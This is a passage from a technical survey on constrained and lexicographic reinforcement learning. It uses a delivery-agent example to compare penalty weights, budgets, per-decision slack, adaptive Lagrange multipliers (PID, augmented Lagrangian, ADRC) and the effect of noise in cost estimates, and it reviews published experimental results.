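Comparing the Lagrangian with the lowest possible reward, R_min, is more reliable. Any policy within the budget has a Lagrangian value of at least R_min, because its term −λ·(C(π) − d) is zero or positive. If the largest Lagrangian value falls below R_min, no policy meets the budget. For the delivery agent at a budget of 0.01, this happens once λ passes 300. The proof requires the true maximum over policies, which training may not find, so for a trained agent the comparison is only evidence that the budget is impossible.

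### Slater's condition

Much of the theory behind Lagrangian methods assumes Slater's condition, that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. The Slater margin, ζ = d − C_min, then limits the size of the multiplier. Write R* for the best reward within the budget. At λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian value above R*. The lexicographic optimum has cost C_min, so its value is R_L + λ*·ζ, and therefore

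λ* ≤ (R* − R_L)/ζ ≤ (R_max − R_min)/ζ

At a budget of 0.035, the first bound is 1.5/0.015 = 100, which equals λ*. The second is 9/0.015 = 600, but it can be computed from only the reward range and the margin.

Under strict priority, ζ is zero and the second bound becomes infinite. The inequality used to derive the first bound reduces to R_L ≤ R_L, which gives no information about λ*.

A finite multiplier may still exist. In a finite MDP with a shared discount factor, the second-stage problem is a linear program, and a linear program with an optimum always has finite multipliers, whether or not Slater's condition holds. If costs curve near their minimum, there may be none. Recall the vehicle that earns a reward of x and incurs a cost of x²/2 at speed x. With a slack of τ its best speed is √(2τ), and the multiplier is 1/√(2τ). The two problems respond very differently to a shrinking slack:

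| Slack τ | Delivery agent, λ* | Delivery agent, bound 9/τ | Vehicle, λ* | Vehicle, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 900 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 90,000 | 71 | 0.014 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 9 million | 707 | 0.0014 |
| 0 | 100 or more | infinite | none | 0 |

As the slack shrinks, the bound for the delivery agent grows without limit, while the true multiplier stays at 100. For the vehicle, the multiplier itself has to grow tenfold each time the slack shrinks a hundredfold. With no slack, the vehicle must park, and no finite λ achieves that. For the network that received the same input at two junctions, a slack of 0.0001 lets the probability of turning left rise from 0.5 to 0.51, and the multiplier is 100.

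A designer can check for a curved cost by solving the second stage at several values of τ and comparing the resulting λ. If λ grows steadily as τ shrinks, the cost is probably curved. A constant λ is weaker evidence that the cost is linear, because a small gap between two policies may affect λ only at a smaller slack. For example, with Route 1 at 0.0199, λ* is 100 at a slack of 0.001 and 30,000 at a slack of 0.00005.

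### Combining a budget with a weight

For the delivery agent, a budget with slack approximates strict priority less well than an exact weight, because any positive slack lets the agent sometimes take Route 3, while any weight above 100 rules it out. However, the budget keeps the excess cost within τ even if K is unknown or infinite.

A designer can use both:

maximise R(π) − w·C(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C_min + τ

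If the weight w is above K, the agent leaves the slack unused. If w is too small, the budget still limits the cost. For example, with a slack of 0.001, a weight of 110 leads to Route 2, at a cost of 0.02. A weight of 90 leads to a mixture with a cost of 0.021. Without the budget, it would lead to Route 3, at a cost of 0.05.

### Slack at each decision

Slack can also apply to individual decisions instead of the total cost. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) uses an algorithm called lexicographic value iteration, which first computes the best achievable value of the top objective in every state. It then discards every action whose value is more than a small amount η below the best, and optimises the next objective over the remaining actions.

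To limit the total loss to δ, Wray and colleagues set the slack for each decision to η = (1 − γ)·δ. In the worst case, the agent loses η at every step, and the discounted losses sum to η/(1 − γ) = δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, each decision may add only 0.0001 to the expected cost.

This rule is safe but can leave most of the slack unused. Suppose the first decision of a run can gain ten units of reward for 0.005 of extra cost, and no later decision allows any trade. The solution to a constrained MDP with a total slack of 0.01 makes this trade, but lexicographic value iteration does not, because 0.005 is larger than 0.0001. The lost reward could be any amount. This agrees with a result by Pineda and colleagues, which Miura and colleagues report, that restricting actions state by state can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Wray and colleagues themselves note that constrained MDPs can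 express slack and are potentially more general.

A designer who wants strict priority may see the refusal as an advantage. In the delivery problem, which has only one decision, a per-decision slack of 0.01 rules out Routes 3 and 4, so the agent takes Route 2. A budget of 0.03 allows the same slack, but the agent uses it by taking Route 3 on one trip in three.

Skalse and colleagues turn per-decision slack into a learning algorithm. For every action in every state, the agent keeps one estimate of the total future cost and another of the total future reward. To choose an action, it:

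1. keeps the actions whose estimated cost is within τ of the lowest;
2. of those, keeps the actions whose estimated reward is within τ of the highest;
3. picks at random from what remains.

It also takes a completely random action with a small probability that shrinks over time. In the Q-learning version, the agent updates its reward estimates assuming it will choose only among the low-cost actions in the next state. Otherwise the estimates would include rewards it could earn only by breaking the rule later.

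The slack τ has to be positive because the cost estimates are never exact during training. Routes 1 and 2 have the same cost, but their estimates might be 0.0199 and 0.0201, and with τ = 0 the agent would discard Route 2 and lose 3 units of reward. A slack that shrinks to zero faster than the estimates converge can also exclude a tied action permanently.

The slack also has to be small. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns a lexicographic optimum in a finite MDP if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state, given standard conditions on exploration and learning rates. Taken literally, this condition rules out every positive τ in the delivery problem, because Routes 1 and 2 have equal costs. But their proof uses the condition only to separate better actions from worse ones, so τ only needs to be smaller than the smallest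 positive difference. For the delivery agent, any τ below 0.03 is small enough.

They call the condition quite strong, since a designer usually can't work out the limit in advance. But it is easier to meet than the corresponding condition on a penalty weight. At the rarely reached level crossing, the riskier action's excess cost is 0.000001 averaged over all trips but 0.01 at the crossing itself, so a slack of 0.005 is small enough to exclude that action.

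If the slack is too large, the limiting excess cost is still at most τ/(1 − γ), and the reward falls short of R_L by at most the same amount. The cost bound is tight, because an agent that could avoid all cost but incurs τ at every step stays within the slack at each decision and incurs a total of τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.001 permits an excess of 0.1. The guarantee covers only the top two objectives. If there is a third, slack in the second can lead to actions whose value on the third is arbitrarily bad.

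In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues set the slack to between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the best estimated value, depending on the task. They also suggest rounding the estimates to low precision, which makes close values tie without a separate setting.

Some optimisation solvers apply a similar per-decision rule to linear programs, which could surprise a designer who enters a total slack. According to AIMMS's manual page *Multi-Objective Optimization*, when some variables must be whole numbers, CPLEX's tolerance on ranked objectives limits how far the first objective can deviate from its optimum. In a linear program, the tolerance is instead a threshold on each variable's "reduced cost", the rate at which the first objective worsens as that variable rises from zero. CPLEX fixes every unused variable whose reduced cost is above the threshold and leaves the others free. Gurobi's *ObjNAbsTol*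 describes a similar exception for the Gurobi solver.

For a finite MDP in which every state is a possible starting state, the reduced cost of an action is the extra expected cost of taking it once and minimising cost afterwards. A CPLEX tolerance of τ therefore acts as slack on each decision, and the total excess can reach τ/(1 − γ). A designer can avoid this by running the two stages separately, with the budget as an explicit constraint in the second. AIMMS suggests adding a dummy binary variable so that CPLEX uses the other rule.

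### A slack that shrinks during training

The second algorithm by Skalse and colleagues, a policy-gradient method for neural networks, uses a Lagrange multiplier in its second stage. It runs both stages at the same time but at different speeds. The value estimates change fastest, then the policy's response to cost, then its response to reward, and finally the multiplier. Each part can therefore be updated as if the faster parts had finished changing and the slower parts were fixed.

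The slack τ shrinks towards zero during training, faster than the slowest of the policy's learning rates. It is positive at every step, so Slater's condition always holds, but the limiting problem has no slack. Each update follows a weighted sum of the cost and reward gradients, so the algorithm in effect uses a penalty whose weight changes during training.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the base algorithm finds a local or global optimum for a single objective, the lexicographic version finds the corresponding lexicographic optimum, up to some error. The error depends on how well the networks can represent policies and values.

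The error term in the proof includes the network's representation error multiplied by the size of a Lagrange multiplier. This multiplier belongs to a constraint that is tightened slightly to allow for the same representation error. Once τ is smaller than this tightening, no policy meets the tighter constraint and the multiplier is infinite. The bound therefore seems to be informative only if τ stops shrinking before then or the representation error is zero. Skalse and colleagues take the error to be zero for policies stored in a table and for very large networks.

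### Two stages with recorded data

LexiSafe, by Yang and colleagues, applies the two stages to a fixed set of recorded runs, so the agent breaks no rules while it learns. But the agent cannot try new actions, and its value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data may be badly wrong. LexiSafe therefore estimates values only for recorded actions and trains the policy to imitate those actions selectively.

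In the first phase, the weight on each recorded action is exp(−β·A_c), where A_c is the action's expected cost relative to the typical cost from that state and β is a positive constant. Actions with below-average cost therefore have the most influence. In the second phase, the weight grows with the action's relative reward and shrinks with λ·A_c, where λ is the multiplier for the preset budget κ. Both phases train the same network, and they can alternate at every training step or run one after the other.

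The main guarantee is that, with high probability, the policy from the first phase has a cost of at most κ plus an error term. The error is proportional to

√(coverage × network size / number of records) / (1 − γ)²

apart from logarithmic factors and the largest cost per step. Coverage is the largest factor by which the learned policy takes any action in any state more often than the recorded policy did. If the recorded drivers took Route 2 on one trip in 100, a policy that always takes it has a coverage factor of 100, and the error is ten times as large as with perfect coverage. Halving the error requires four times as many records. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the effective length of a run and requires 16 times as many.

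The theorem compares the cost with κ, but its proof first compares it with the lowest cost of any policy close to the recorded one. This intermediate result is more useful for strict priority because it bounds the excess cost directly. But if the recorded drivers seldom behaved safely, the lowest cost among policies close to theirs may be far above C_min.

A more serious limitation is that the safety bound applies only to the first-phase policy, while a designer would deploy the second-phase policy. Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound on the second-phase policy's reward shortfall, and they combine the two bounds to estimate how much data LexiSafe needs, but no theorem bounds the second-phase policy's cost. The only protection is λ, which they suggest adjusting with a cost estimate from a random batch of the recorded data. If that estimate reflects the recorded drivers more than the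 current policy, λ can settle at the wrong value.

LexiSafe also extends to several ranked costs, such as crashes first and speeding second, each with its own preset budget. To bring it closer to strict priority, a designer can finish the first phase, estimate the resulting policy's cost, and set κ to that estimate plus a small slack before starting the second phase.

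## Training with a large or adaptive multiplier

An exact weight makes the lexicographic optimum the best policy, but the agent still has to find it by trial and error. A heavy weight makes this search harder because it adds noise to every update and forces the learning algorithm to take small steps. An adaptive multiplier can start low and rise only as far as needed to meet the budget, but it reacts late, which can make the cost swing above and below the budget.

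### Noise from rare violations

Policy-gradient algorithms train a neural network in rounds. In each round the agent makes a batch of trips, and the algorithm scores each trip by its reward minus w times its cost. It then changes the network's parameters slightly, so that the actions from high-scoring trips become more likely. This change follows the gradient, which the algorithm can only estimate from the batch.

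A heavy penalty makes the estimate noisy. A trip on Route 2 breaks the rule with probability 0.02, so its cost has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and its penalty has a variance of 0.0196·w². The penalty's standard deviation is 1.4 at a weight of 10 and 140 at a weight of 1,000, while the rewards of the four routes differ by at most 9. The cost's contribution to the variance of the gradient also grows as w².

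The next table shows how many trips the agent needs on each of two routes before the difference in their average scores is three times its standard error. It assumes that a route earns the same reward on every trip.

| Weight | Trips to tell Route 2 from Route 3 | Trips to tell Route 2 from Route 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 6.8 million | 400 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 830 | 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 680 | 3.9 million |

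When the weight is just above the threshold of 100, Routes 2 and 3 have almost the same penalised value, so the agent needs millions of trips to find out which is better. Raising the weight quickly widens this gap, but it also makes the 3 units of reward that separate Route 2 from Route 1 hard to detect. The best compromise for this agent is a weight between 200 and 300. The lexicographic Q-learning of Skalse and colleagues avoids this compromise by estimating reward and cost separately.

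Small batches make the noise worse. If 2 per cent of trips break the rule, 36 per cent of batches of 50 trips contain no violation. In those batches, trips differ only in reward, so the update takes no account of the safety cost. In a batch with one violation and a weight of 1,000, one trip scores −992 and the other 49 score 8. The update then depends almost entirely on the actions taken during that one trip, whether or not they caused the violation.

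This problem gets worse as the agent improves. At one violation per 1,000 trips, 95 per cent of batches contain none. Larger batches help. A batch of 500 trips on Route 2 contains about ten violations, give or take three. Belouadah and colleagues raise the same objection to exact penalties in deep reinforcement learning, because these penalties need large coefficients, which can amplify errors in the estimated gradient.

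### Smaller steps or a weaker reward signal

Even without noise, a heavy weight limits how far the algorithm can safely move in one update. For the vehicle with reward x and cost x²/2, the gradient of the penalised objective is 1 − w·x, so an update with step size η changes the speed to

x + η·(1 − w·x)

Each update multiplies the difference between the vehicle's speed and the best speed, 1/w, by 1 − η·w, so the difference shrinks only if the step size η is below 2/w. With η = 0.1 and a weight w of 10, the vehicle reaches its best speed in one update. With the same step size and a weight of 100, it alternates forever between standing still and a speed of 0.1, ten times the best speed.

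Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar rule for general policies. Their recommended step size is

1 / (2·(L_R + λ·L_C))

where L_R and L_C are the same smoothness limits as in the bound on the optimiser's error. For large λ it shrinks as 1/λ. The derivation assumes that the penalised objective has a single smooth peak and curves away from it at least as fast as a parabola. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally untrue in reinforcement learning, but a small experiment points the same way. They trained a simulated car with the multiplier fixed at 1 and then at 5, using five runs for each setting. At a multiplier of 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003. At a multiplier of 5, the lower rate worked better.

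Smaller steps slow down everything the agent learns, including which of the safest policies earns the most. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + w has much the same effect. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this rescaling because a large multiplier can otherwise cause excessive changes in the network's parameters. The optimal policy stays the same, since dividing every policy's value by the same number doesn't change their order. But reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + w), which at w = 1,000 is about 0.1 per cent of the total, so the 3-unit difference between Routes 1 and 2 shrinks to 0.003. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, automatically rescale the objective in a similar way.

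### Agents that stop trying

A heavy weight can also stop an agent from learning its task. Suppose an agent can drive a vehicle or leave it parked, which brings no reward and no cost. With enough practice it could earn 8 per trip and break no rules, so skilled driving is the lexicographic optimum. Before training, it earns 5 per trip and breaks a rule on one trip in five. At a weight of 1,000, driving scores 5 − 200 = −195 and parking scores 0, so training teaches the agent to park. Once it always parks, it gets no driving practice and never discovers that it could drive safely. Its cost equals C_min, so a designer who checked only the cost would see nothing wrong.

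At any weight below 25, driving scores above zero from the start, so the agent keeps practising. Once it earns 8 per trip and breaks a rule on one trip in 100, driving scores above zero at any weight below 800. This suggests starting with a low weight and raising it as the agent improves. An adaptive multiplier can do this without a preset schedule.

### Why an adaptive multiplier overshoots

After each round of training, the usual method estimates the current policy's cost C and updates the multiplier:

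λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

Here η is the step size for the multiplier λ, not for the policy. Unless λ reaches zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget. Engineers call this integral control. It prevents a constant error from persisting, because λ keeps rising while the cost is above budget, and a positive λ settles only when the cost equals the budget.

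Its weakness is delay. Suppose the delivery agent mixes Routes 2 and 3 and has a budget of 0.035. The best policy takes each route on half its trips, and λ* is 100. At the start, λ is 0 and the agent always takes Route 3. In each round, λ changes by 2,000·(C − 0.035), and then the share of trips on Route 3 changes by (100 − λ) percentage points.

| Round | λ | Share of trips on Route 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
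| 1 | 30 | 100% | 0.050 |
| 3 | 90 | 100% | 0.050 |
| 5 | 138 | 42% | 0.033 |
| 7 | 108 | 0.3% | 0.020 |
| 9 | 62 | 60% | 0.038 |
| 11 | 93 | 99% | 0.050 |
| 13 | 139 | 38% | 0.031 |

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. By then λ is far too high, and the cost keeps falling. The reverse happens as the cost rises back to the budget. Each cycle takes about eight rounds, and λ peaks about two rounds, or a quarter of a cycle, after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in a simulated four-legged robot and identified it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

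Nothing in this example damps the swings. In the analysis that Stooke and colleagues build on, damping comes from the curvature of the reward and cost, but here both vary linearly with the mixture of routes. In a problem with suitable curvature, the swings would eventually die out.

Averaged over one cycle, λ is about 100 and the cost is about 0.035, the correct values for this budget. Chen and colleagues similarly prove that, with their method, the average cost of all the policies produced during training is within the budget in the long run. A designer who deploys only the last policy has no such guarantee, because here its cost could be anything from 0.020 to 0.050. Saving every policy from a full cycle and choosing one at random for each trip would meet the budget on average.

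Lowering η prolongs violations, while raising it can reduce reward. With η = 20 instead of 2,000, λ rises by 0.3 per round, and the agent stays at a cost of 0.05 for more than 330 rounds before λ reaches 100. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many rounds of violations before the penalty takes full effect. When they raised η in their experiments, the oscillations became smaller and faster and finally disappeared, but the agent also earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes, leaving little opportunity to learn from reward in many rounds.

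### Budgets at or near the minimum cost

If the budget equals C_min, the cost can never fall below it, so the update never lowers λ. With a budget of 0.02 and the other settings unchanged, λ rises to 60, 120, 168 and 175 in the first four rounds. By then the agent always takes Route 2, the cost is 0.02, and λ stops changing. Noisy cost estimates make λ drift upward, but otherwise the adaptive multiplier acts as a penalty weight that rises until it is exact, without the designer having to know K.

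An adaptive multiplier works less well if no finite weight is exact. If the vehicle always drives at its best speed, 1/λ, its cost is 1/(2λ²), so the increases in λ get smaller and λ grows only as the cube root of the number of rounds. Cutting the speed to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds of training.

A multiplier that can't fall also makes timid behaviour permanent. If λ rises too high while the agent still drives badly, the agent parks, its cost drops to the minimum, and λ stays where it is. A small slack τ lets λ fall, but by no more than η·τ per round, so with a tight budget λ falls much more slowly than it rises after violations. With a slack of 0.001, the delivery agent's λ rises by 58 in the first round and later falls by at most 2 per round. It reaches 174, then takes about 37 rounds to return to 100.

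### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues reduce the delay with a PID controller, a standard tool in industrial control whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. It sets the multiplier from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_prev))

I is the running sum of C − d, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero, and C_prev is the cost in the previous round. The designer chooses the three constants, called gains. With K_P = K_D = 0, this becomes the ordinary update.

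The proportional term depends on the current overrun, so it shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. In the example with a budget of 0.035, setting both K_P and K_I to 2,000 nearly removes the oscillation. After its first descent, the cost never drops below 0.032, and from round 8 it stays within 0.001 of the budget. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still within the budget. It has no effect while the cost is falling.

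Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common policy-gradient algorithm) on Safety Gym tasks. On a difficult task with the four-legged robot, a proportional term removed the oscillations at budgets from 50 to 200 and kept the reward high. On another task with this robot, they compared final reward with total overrun during training, using four runs for each of many values of K_I. The proportional term achieved combinations of high reward and low overrun that the integral update never reached. In the four environments where they varied K_I, the proportional term reduced total overrun for every K_I below about 0.1, above which the integral term dominated. A derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the budget.

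These results are strong, but they come from one research group's hand-tuned settings and don't establish that the same controller gains suit other tasks. Suitable gains also depend on units. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, λ* also rises tenfold, and all three gains have to rise with it.

Stooke and colleagues therefore propose a further rescaling. In each round, they multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. With this rescaling, multiplying all rewards by 0.1 or 10 made almost no difference to learning on a simple navigation task.

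### Penalties that act at once

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the ordinary multiplier λ and adds a squared penalty, (ρ/2)·v², where v is the overrun. The policy is then updated as if the multiplier were λ + ρ·v. The extra term appears as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and vanishes when the cost returns to it, so it damps oscillations much as proportional control does. Stooke and colleagues point out that the squared penalty also brings in the curvature of the cost, which can weaken the damping.

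*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to algorithms that use a neural network to give every state its own multiplier. Oscillation is worse in these algorithms because the network generalises, so if λ overshoots in one state, it also rises in similar states, including safe ones. The method adds a squared penalty and trains the multiplier network to predict a calculated target for each state, instead of adjusting its parameters directly in response to violations.

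CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, divides the squared penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy network's parameters. The correction is therefore weaker where a small parameter change alters the cost a great deal, to avoid overshooting, and stronger where the cost barely responds. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls what fraction of the overrun each correction aims to remove.

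Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit, though its margin over the most similar methods was sometimes small. On the PointGoal task, CSPO earned 23.8, compared with 23.1 for an augmented Lagrangian without the gradient scaling and 21.8 for the ordinary adaptive multiplier. On a running task, a PID controller earned 2,798 within the limit, while CSPO earned 2,008.

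They set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the other tasks, so part of the advantage may come from tuning. Their theory also assumes Slater's condition, which fails at d = C_min.

### Tightening the budget gradually

Much of the overshoot comes from the start of training, when an agent far over budget drives λ up before it has had time to respond. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, avoid this with a temporary budget. It starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost is steady at first, the fraction of the initial gap that remains after time t is

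(1 + c·t)·e^(−c·t)

where c sets the speed. At c = 0.1, 74 per cent of the gap remains after 10 units of time and 4 per cent after 50.

The method also draws on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique for controlling machines whose behaviour engineers can't model exactly. An observer, a small running calculation, estimates how much of the change in cost comes from factors other than λ, such as noise or a shift in the policy. The controller then adjusts λ to cancel that disturbance. The PID rule is a special case of this approach.

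Zhang and colleagues combined each way of updating the multiplier with four learning algorithms. The table shows the percentage of training in which the agent exceeded its limit on a simulated racing car task.

| Learning algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

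The improvement is large for PPO and TRPO, though the PPO figures have standard deviations of about 20 points. It is small for DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience, but on a box-pushing task ADRC cut TD3's violation rate from 81 to 41 per cent. The paper's headline reduction of 74 per cent is a maximum rather than a typical result.

In a separate test with PPO on the racing task, the full method was over the limit for 33 per cent of training. Removing the temporary budget raised this to 65 per cent, and removing the observer's adjustment raised it to 54 per cent. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by tightening the budget gradually, which is easy to add to any multiplier update. The method still needs tuning, since changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 per cent. Even the worst setting had a lower rate than the PID controller,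 which was at 79 per cent.

A temporary budget makes training smoother by allowing more cost early on. The extra cost matters little in a simulator, but it may be unacceptable if the agent learns in the real world.

### Matching the learning rate to the multiplier

The methods above change how λ moves. Chen and colleagues instead change how the policy responds, by lowering its learning rate as λ rises. Their theoretical step size depends on constants that are expensive to estimate, so in practice they use one of two simple rules:

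0.001/(λ + 3) or 0.015/(λ + 6)²

Both rules give a learning rate of about 0.000125 at λ = 5. At λ = 100, the first gives about 0.00001 and the second about 0.000001. For plain gradient steps, the first rule is equivalent to dividing the objective by λ + 3, so it weakens the reward signal in the same way that rescaling by 1 + λ does.

Chen and colleagues compared these rules with four constant learning rates on four simulated tasks, using a PID controller for λ and five runs per setting. The adaptive rules outperformed every constant rate on two tasks and matched the best one on the other two. Their main benefit seems to be less tuning. On one of the car tasks, they multiplied all the learning rates by factors from 0.2 to 4. Across these settings, the average reward had a standard deviation of 41 with a constant rate and about 15 with either adaptive rule. The best result within the cost limit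 was between 536 and 542 for all three. Averaged over the settings, the first adaptive rule had a cost of 11.0, above the limit of 10, while the constant rate had a cost of 9.0.

### Comparing fixed and adaptive multipliers

Each paper that proposes one of these methods reports that its own method works best. Spoor and colleagues, who were not proposing a new update rule, ran a larger comparison using PPO on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four of the tasks, a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four it has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit.

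The researchers trained agents at 25 fixed multipliers, with ten runs of each, and chose the best multiplier for each of two cost limits on every task. They then compared these multipliers with the ordinary adaptive update, which they call gradient ascent, and with a PID controller. They made 2,480 runs in total, each of 35 million steps.

No method was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. The counts below are based on the methods' average results. The tighter and looser limits are 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for speed.

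| | Fixed multiplier | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the limit, tighter limits | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Met the limit, looser limits | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Highest reward within the limit, tighter limits | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Highest reward within the limit, looser limits | 1 | 2 | 4 |

On one task, no method met the looser limit. The tighter limits are closer to strict priority, and gradient ascent did best there. The difference was largest on the navigation task PointGoal1. With a cost limit of 10, gradient ascent reached a cost of 9.06 and a reward of 6.62, while PID reached a cost of 27.47 and a reward of 22.34. PID earned more reward because it exceeded the limit, not because it learned better. When Spoor and colleagues raised the limit to 25, gradient ascent earned a similar reward of 22.83, at a cost of 25.52.

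The likely reason is the choice of gains. Spoor and colleagues used only one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. They describe it as the most common in practice and list not testing others as a limitation. Gradient ascent used a step size of 0.035, 350 times K_I. In PointGoal1, the best fixed multiplier for a limit of 10 was 4.67, and λ started at 1. With one update per 20,000 steps, the integral term could reach 4.67 by the end of training only if the cost averaged 21 above the limit throughout. The proportional term was negligible, since an overrun of 17 added only 0.0017 to λ. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1.

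The other navigation tasks fit this explanation. At a limit of 10, the best fixed multipliers were 1.07, 2.24, 4.67 and 7.95. PID met the limit only on the task where the best multiplier was 1.07, close to PID's starting value. The study therefore shows that a PID controller with common settings can fail badly at tight limits, but not how a well-tuned one would perform, because damping had almost no effect in these runs.

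Results for PID also vary widely between papers. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, Belouadah and colleagues report a reward of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1 for PID, while Spoor and colleagues report a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8. The two papers' rewards for the ordinary update differ by about 1.

Spoor and colleagues used the rescaling that gives reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1, so the effective penalty weight changed during training even when λ was fixed. A designer therefore can't use their multipliers as the weight w in the objective R − w·C. With exact gradients and small steps, any λ above 1 would lower the cost at every update, because the cost part of the update would always be larger than the reward part. Noise in the estimated gradients may be why the costs varied gradually with λ instead of jumping at 1.

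Even the best fixed multiplier was unreliable. On the task with the four-legged Ant robot, at the tighter cost limit, it produced an average reward of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while both adaptive methods earned more than 3,300. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing any method at several cost limits. For an adaptive multiplier, plotting λ over time is also useful. If λ is still rising and the cost is still over budget when training ends, the agent needs to train longer or with a larger gain before its final cost is a fair test of the method.

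## Allowing for noise in the cost estimates

An agent has to compare policies using estimates of their costs. These estimates contain sampling noise because they come from a limited number of trips, and they may leave out violations that the monitor missed. A penalty, a budget or a strict ordering that would pick the right route from the true costs can pick the wrong one from the estimates.

### Four routes with 1,000 trips each

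Suppose the delivery agent has made 1,000 trips on each route and knows the rewards exactly. If a trip breaks the rule with probability C, the observed share of trips with a violation has a standard error of

√( C·(1 − C) / 1,000 )

The standard error of the cost estimate is 0.0044 for each of Routes 1 and 2 and 0.0069 for Route 3. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 0.0082 for Routes 2 and 3 and 0.0063 for Routes 1 and 2.

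Route 3 earns 3 more than Route 2, so an agent with penalty weight w prefers Route 3 if its estimated cost is less than 3/w above Route 2's. At a weight of 200, this limit is 0.015. The true difference in cost is 0.03, so the agent wrongly prefers Route 3 only if it underestimates the difference by more than 0.015, or 1.83 standard errors. Under a normal approximation, the probability of this is 3.4 per cent.

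Route 1 earns 3 less than Route 2, so the agent prefers it only if its estimated cost is lower by more than 3/w. The true costs are equal. At a weight of 200 the estimates have to differ by 0.015 in Route 1's favour, or 2.40 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.8 per cent. The same calculation at other weights gives:

| Weight | Limit, 3/w | Chance of preferring Route 3 to Route 2 | Chance of preferring Route 1 to Route 2 |
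|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.05% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.01% | 48% |

Increasing the weight makes the unsafe mistake, choosing Route 3, less common and the wasteful one, choosing Route 1, more common. At a weight of 200, the risk of choosing Route 3 adds about 0.001 to the expected cost, and the risk of choosing Route 1 reduces the expected reward by about 0.025. At a weight of 1,000, the figures are 0.000015 and 0.95. Raising the weight from 200 to 1,000 therefore prevents about one violation per 1,000 trips but reduces the reward by nearly 12 per cent.

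### A weight acts as a slack

If two policies differ in reward by Δ, the agent chooses the one with the higher reward whenever its estimated extra cost is below Δ/w. The limit 3/w is the case where Δ = 3. A strict ordering with slack τ applies the same test with τ in place of Δ/w. For Routes 2 and 3, a weight of 200 and a slack of 0.015 therefore lead to the same mistakes equally often.

The two methods give different results when the routes' rewards change. If Route 3 earned 38, it would be worth 30 more than Route 2, and a weight of 200 would act as a slack of 0.15. The agent would then take Route 3 almost every time, despite its higher cost. With a fixed slack of 0.015, the chance of choosing it would still be 3.4 per cent. A designer who wants strict priority because no reward should justify a violation has good reason to prefer the fixed slack.

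A penalty does better when little reward is at stake. If Route 1 earned only 0.03 less than Route 2, a weight of 200 would act as a slack of 0.00015. Noise would then determine the choice, but the wrong choice would lose only 0.03 in reward.

With no slack, noise decides between Routes 1 and 2, and the agent loses 3 units of reward about half the time. In about 6 per cent of cases the violation counts match exactly, and the agent then chooses the route with the higher reward. More data does not help, because the true difference in violations is zero but the estimates will nearly always differ slightly. More data does help with a finite weight. At a weight of 1,000, the chance of preferring Route 1 falls from 32 per cent with 1,000 trips per route to 6.5 per cent with 10,000, and to about one in a million with 100,000.

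Another option is to let the slack shrink as data accumulate. Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025) study this for lexicographic bandits in *Beyond the Lower Bound*. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes noisy results on several ranked objectives. Their simpler algorithm starts with the top objective and discards any option whose estimated value is more than 2c below the best, where c is a confidence width that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials. Once only the tied options remain, the algorithm moves on to the next objective.

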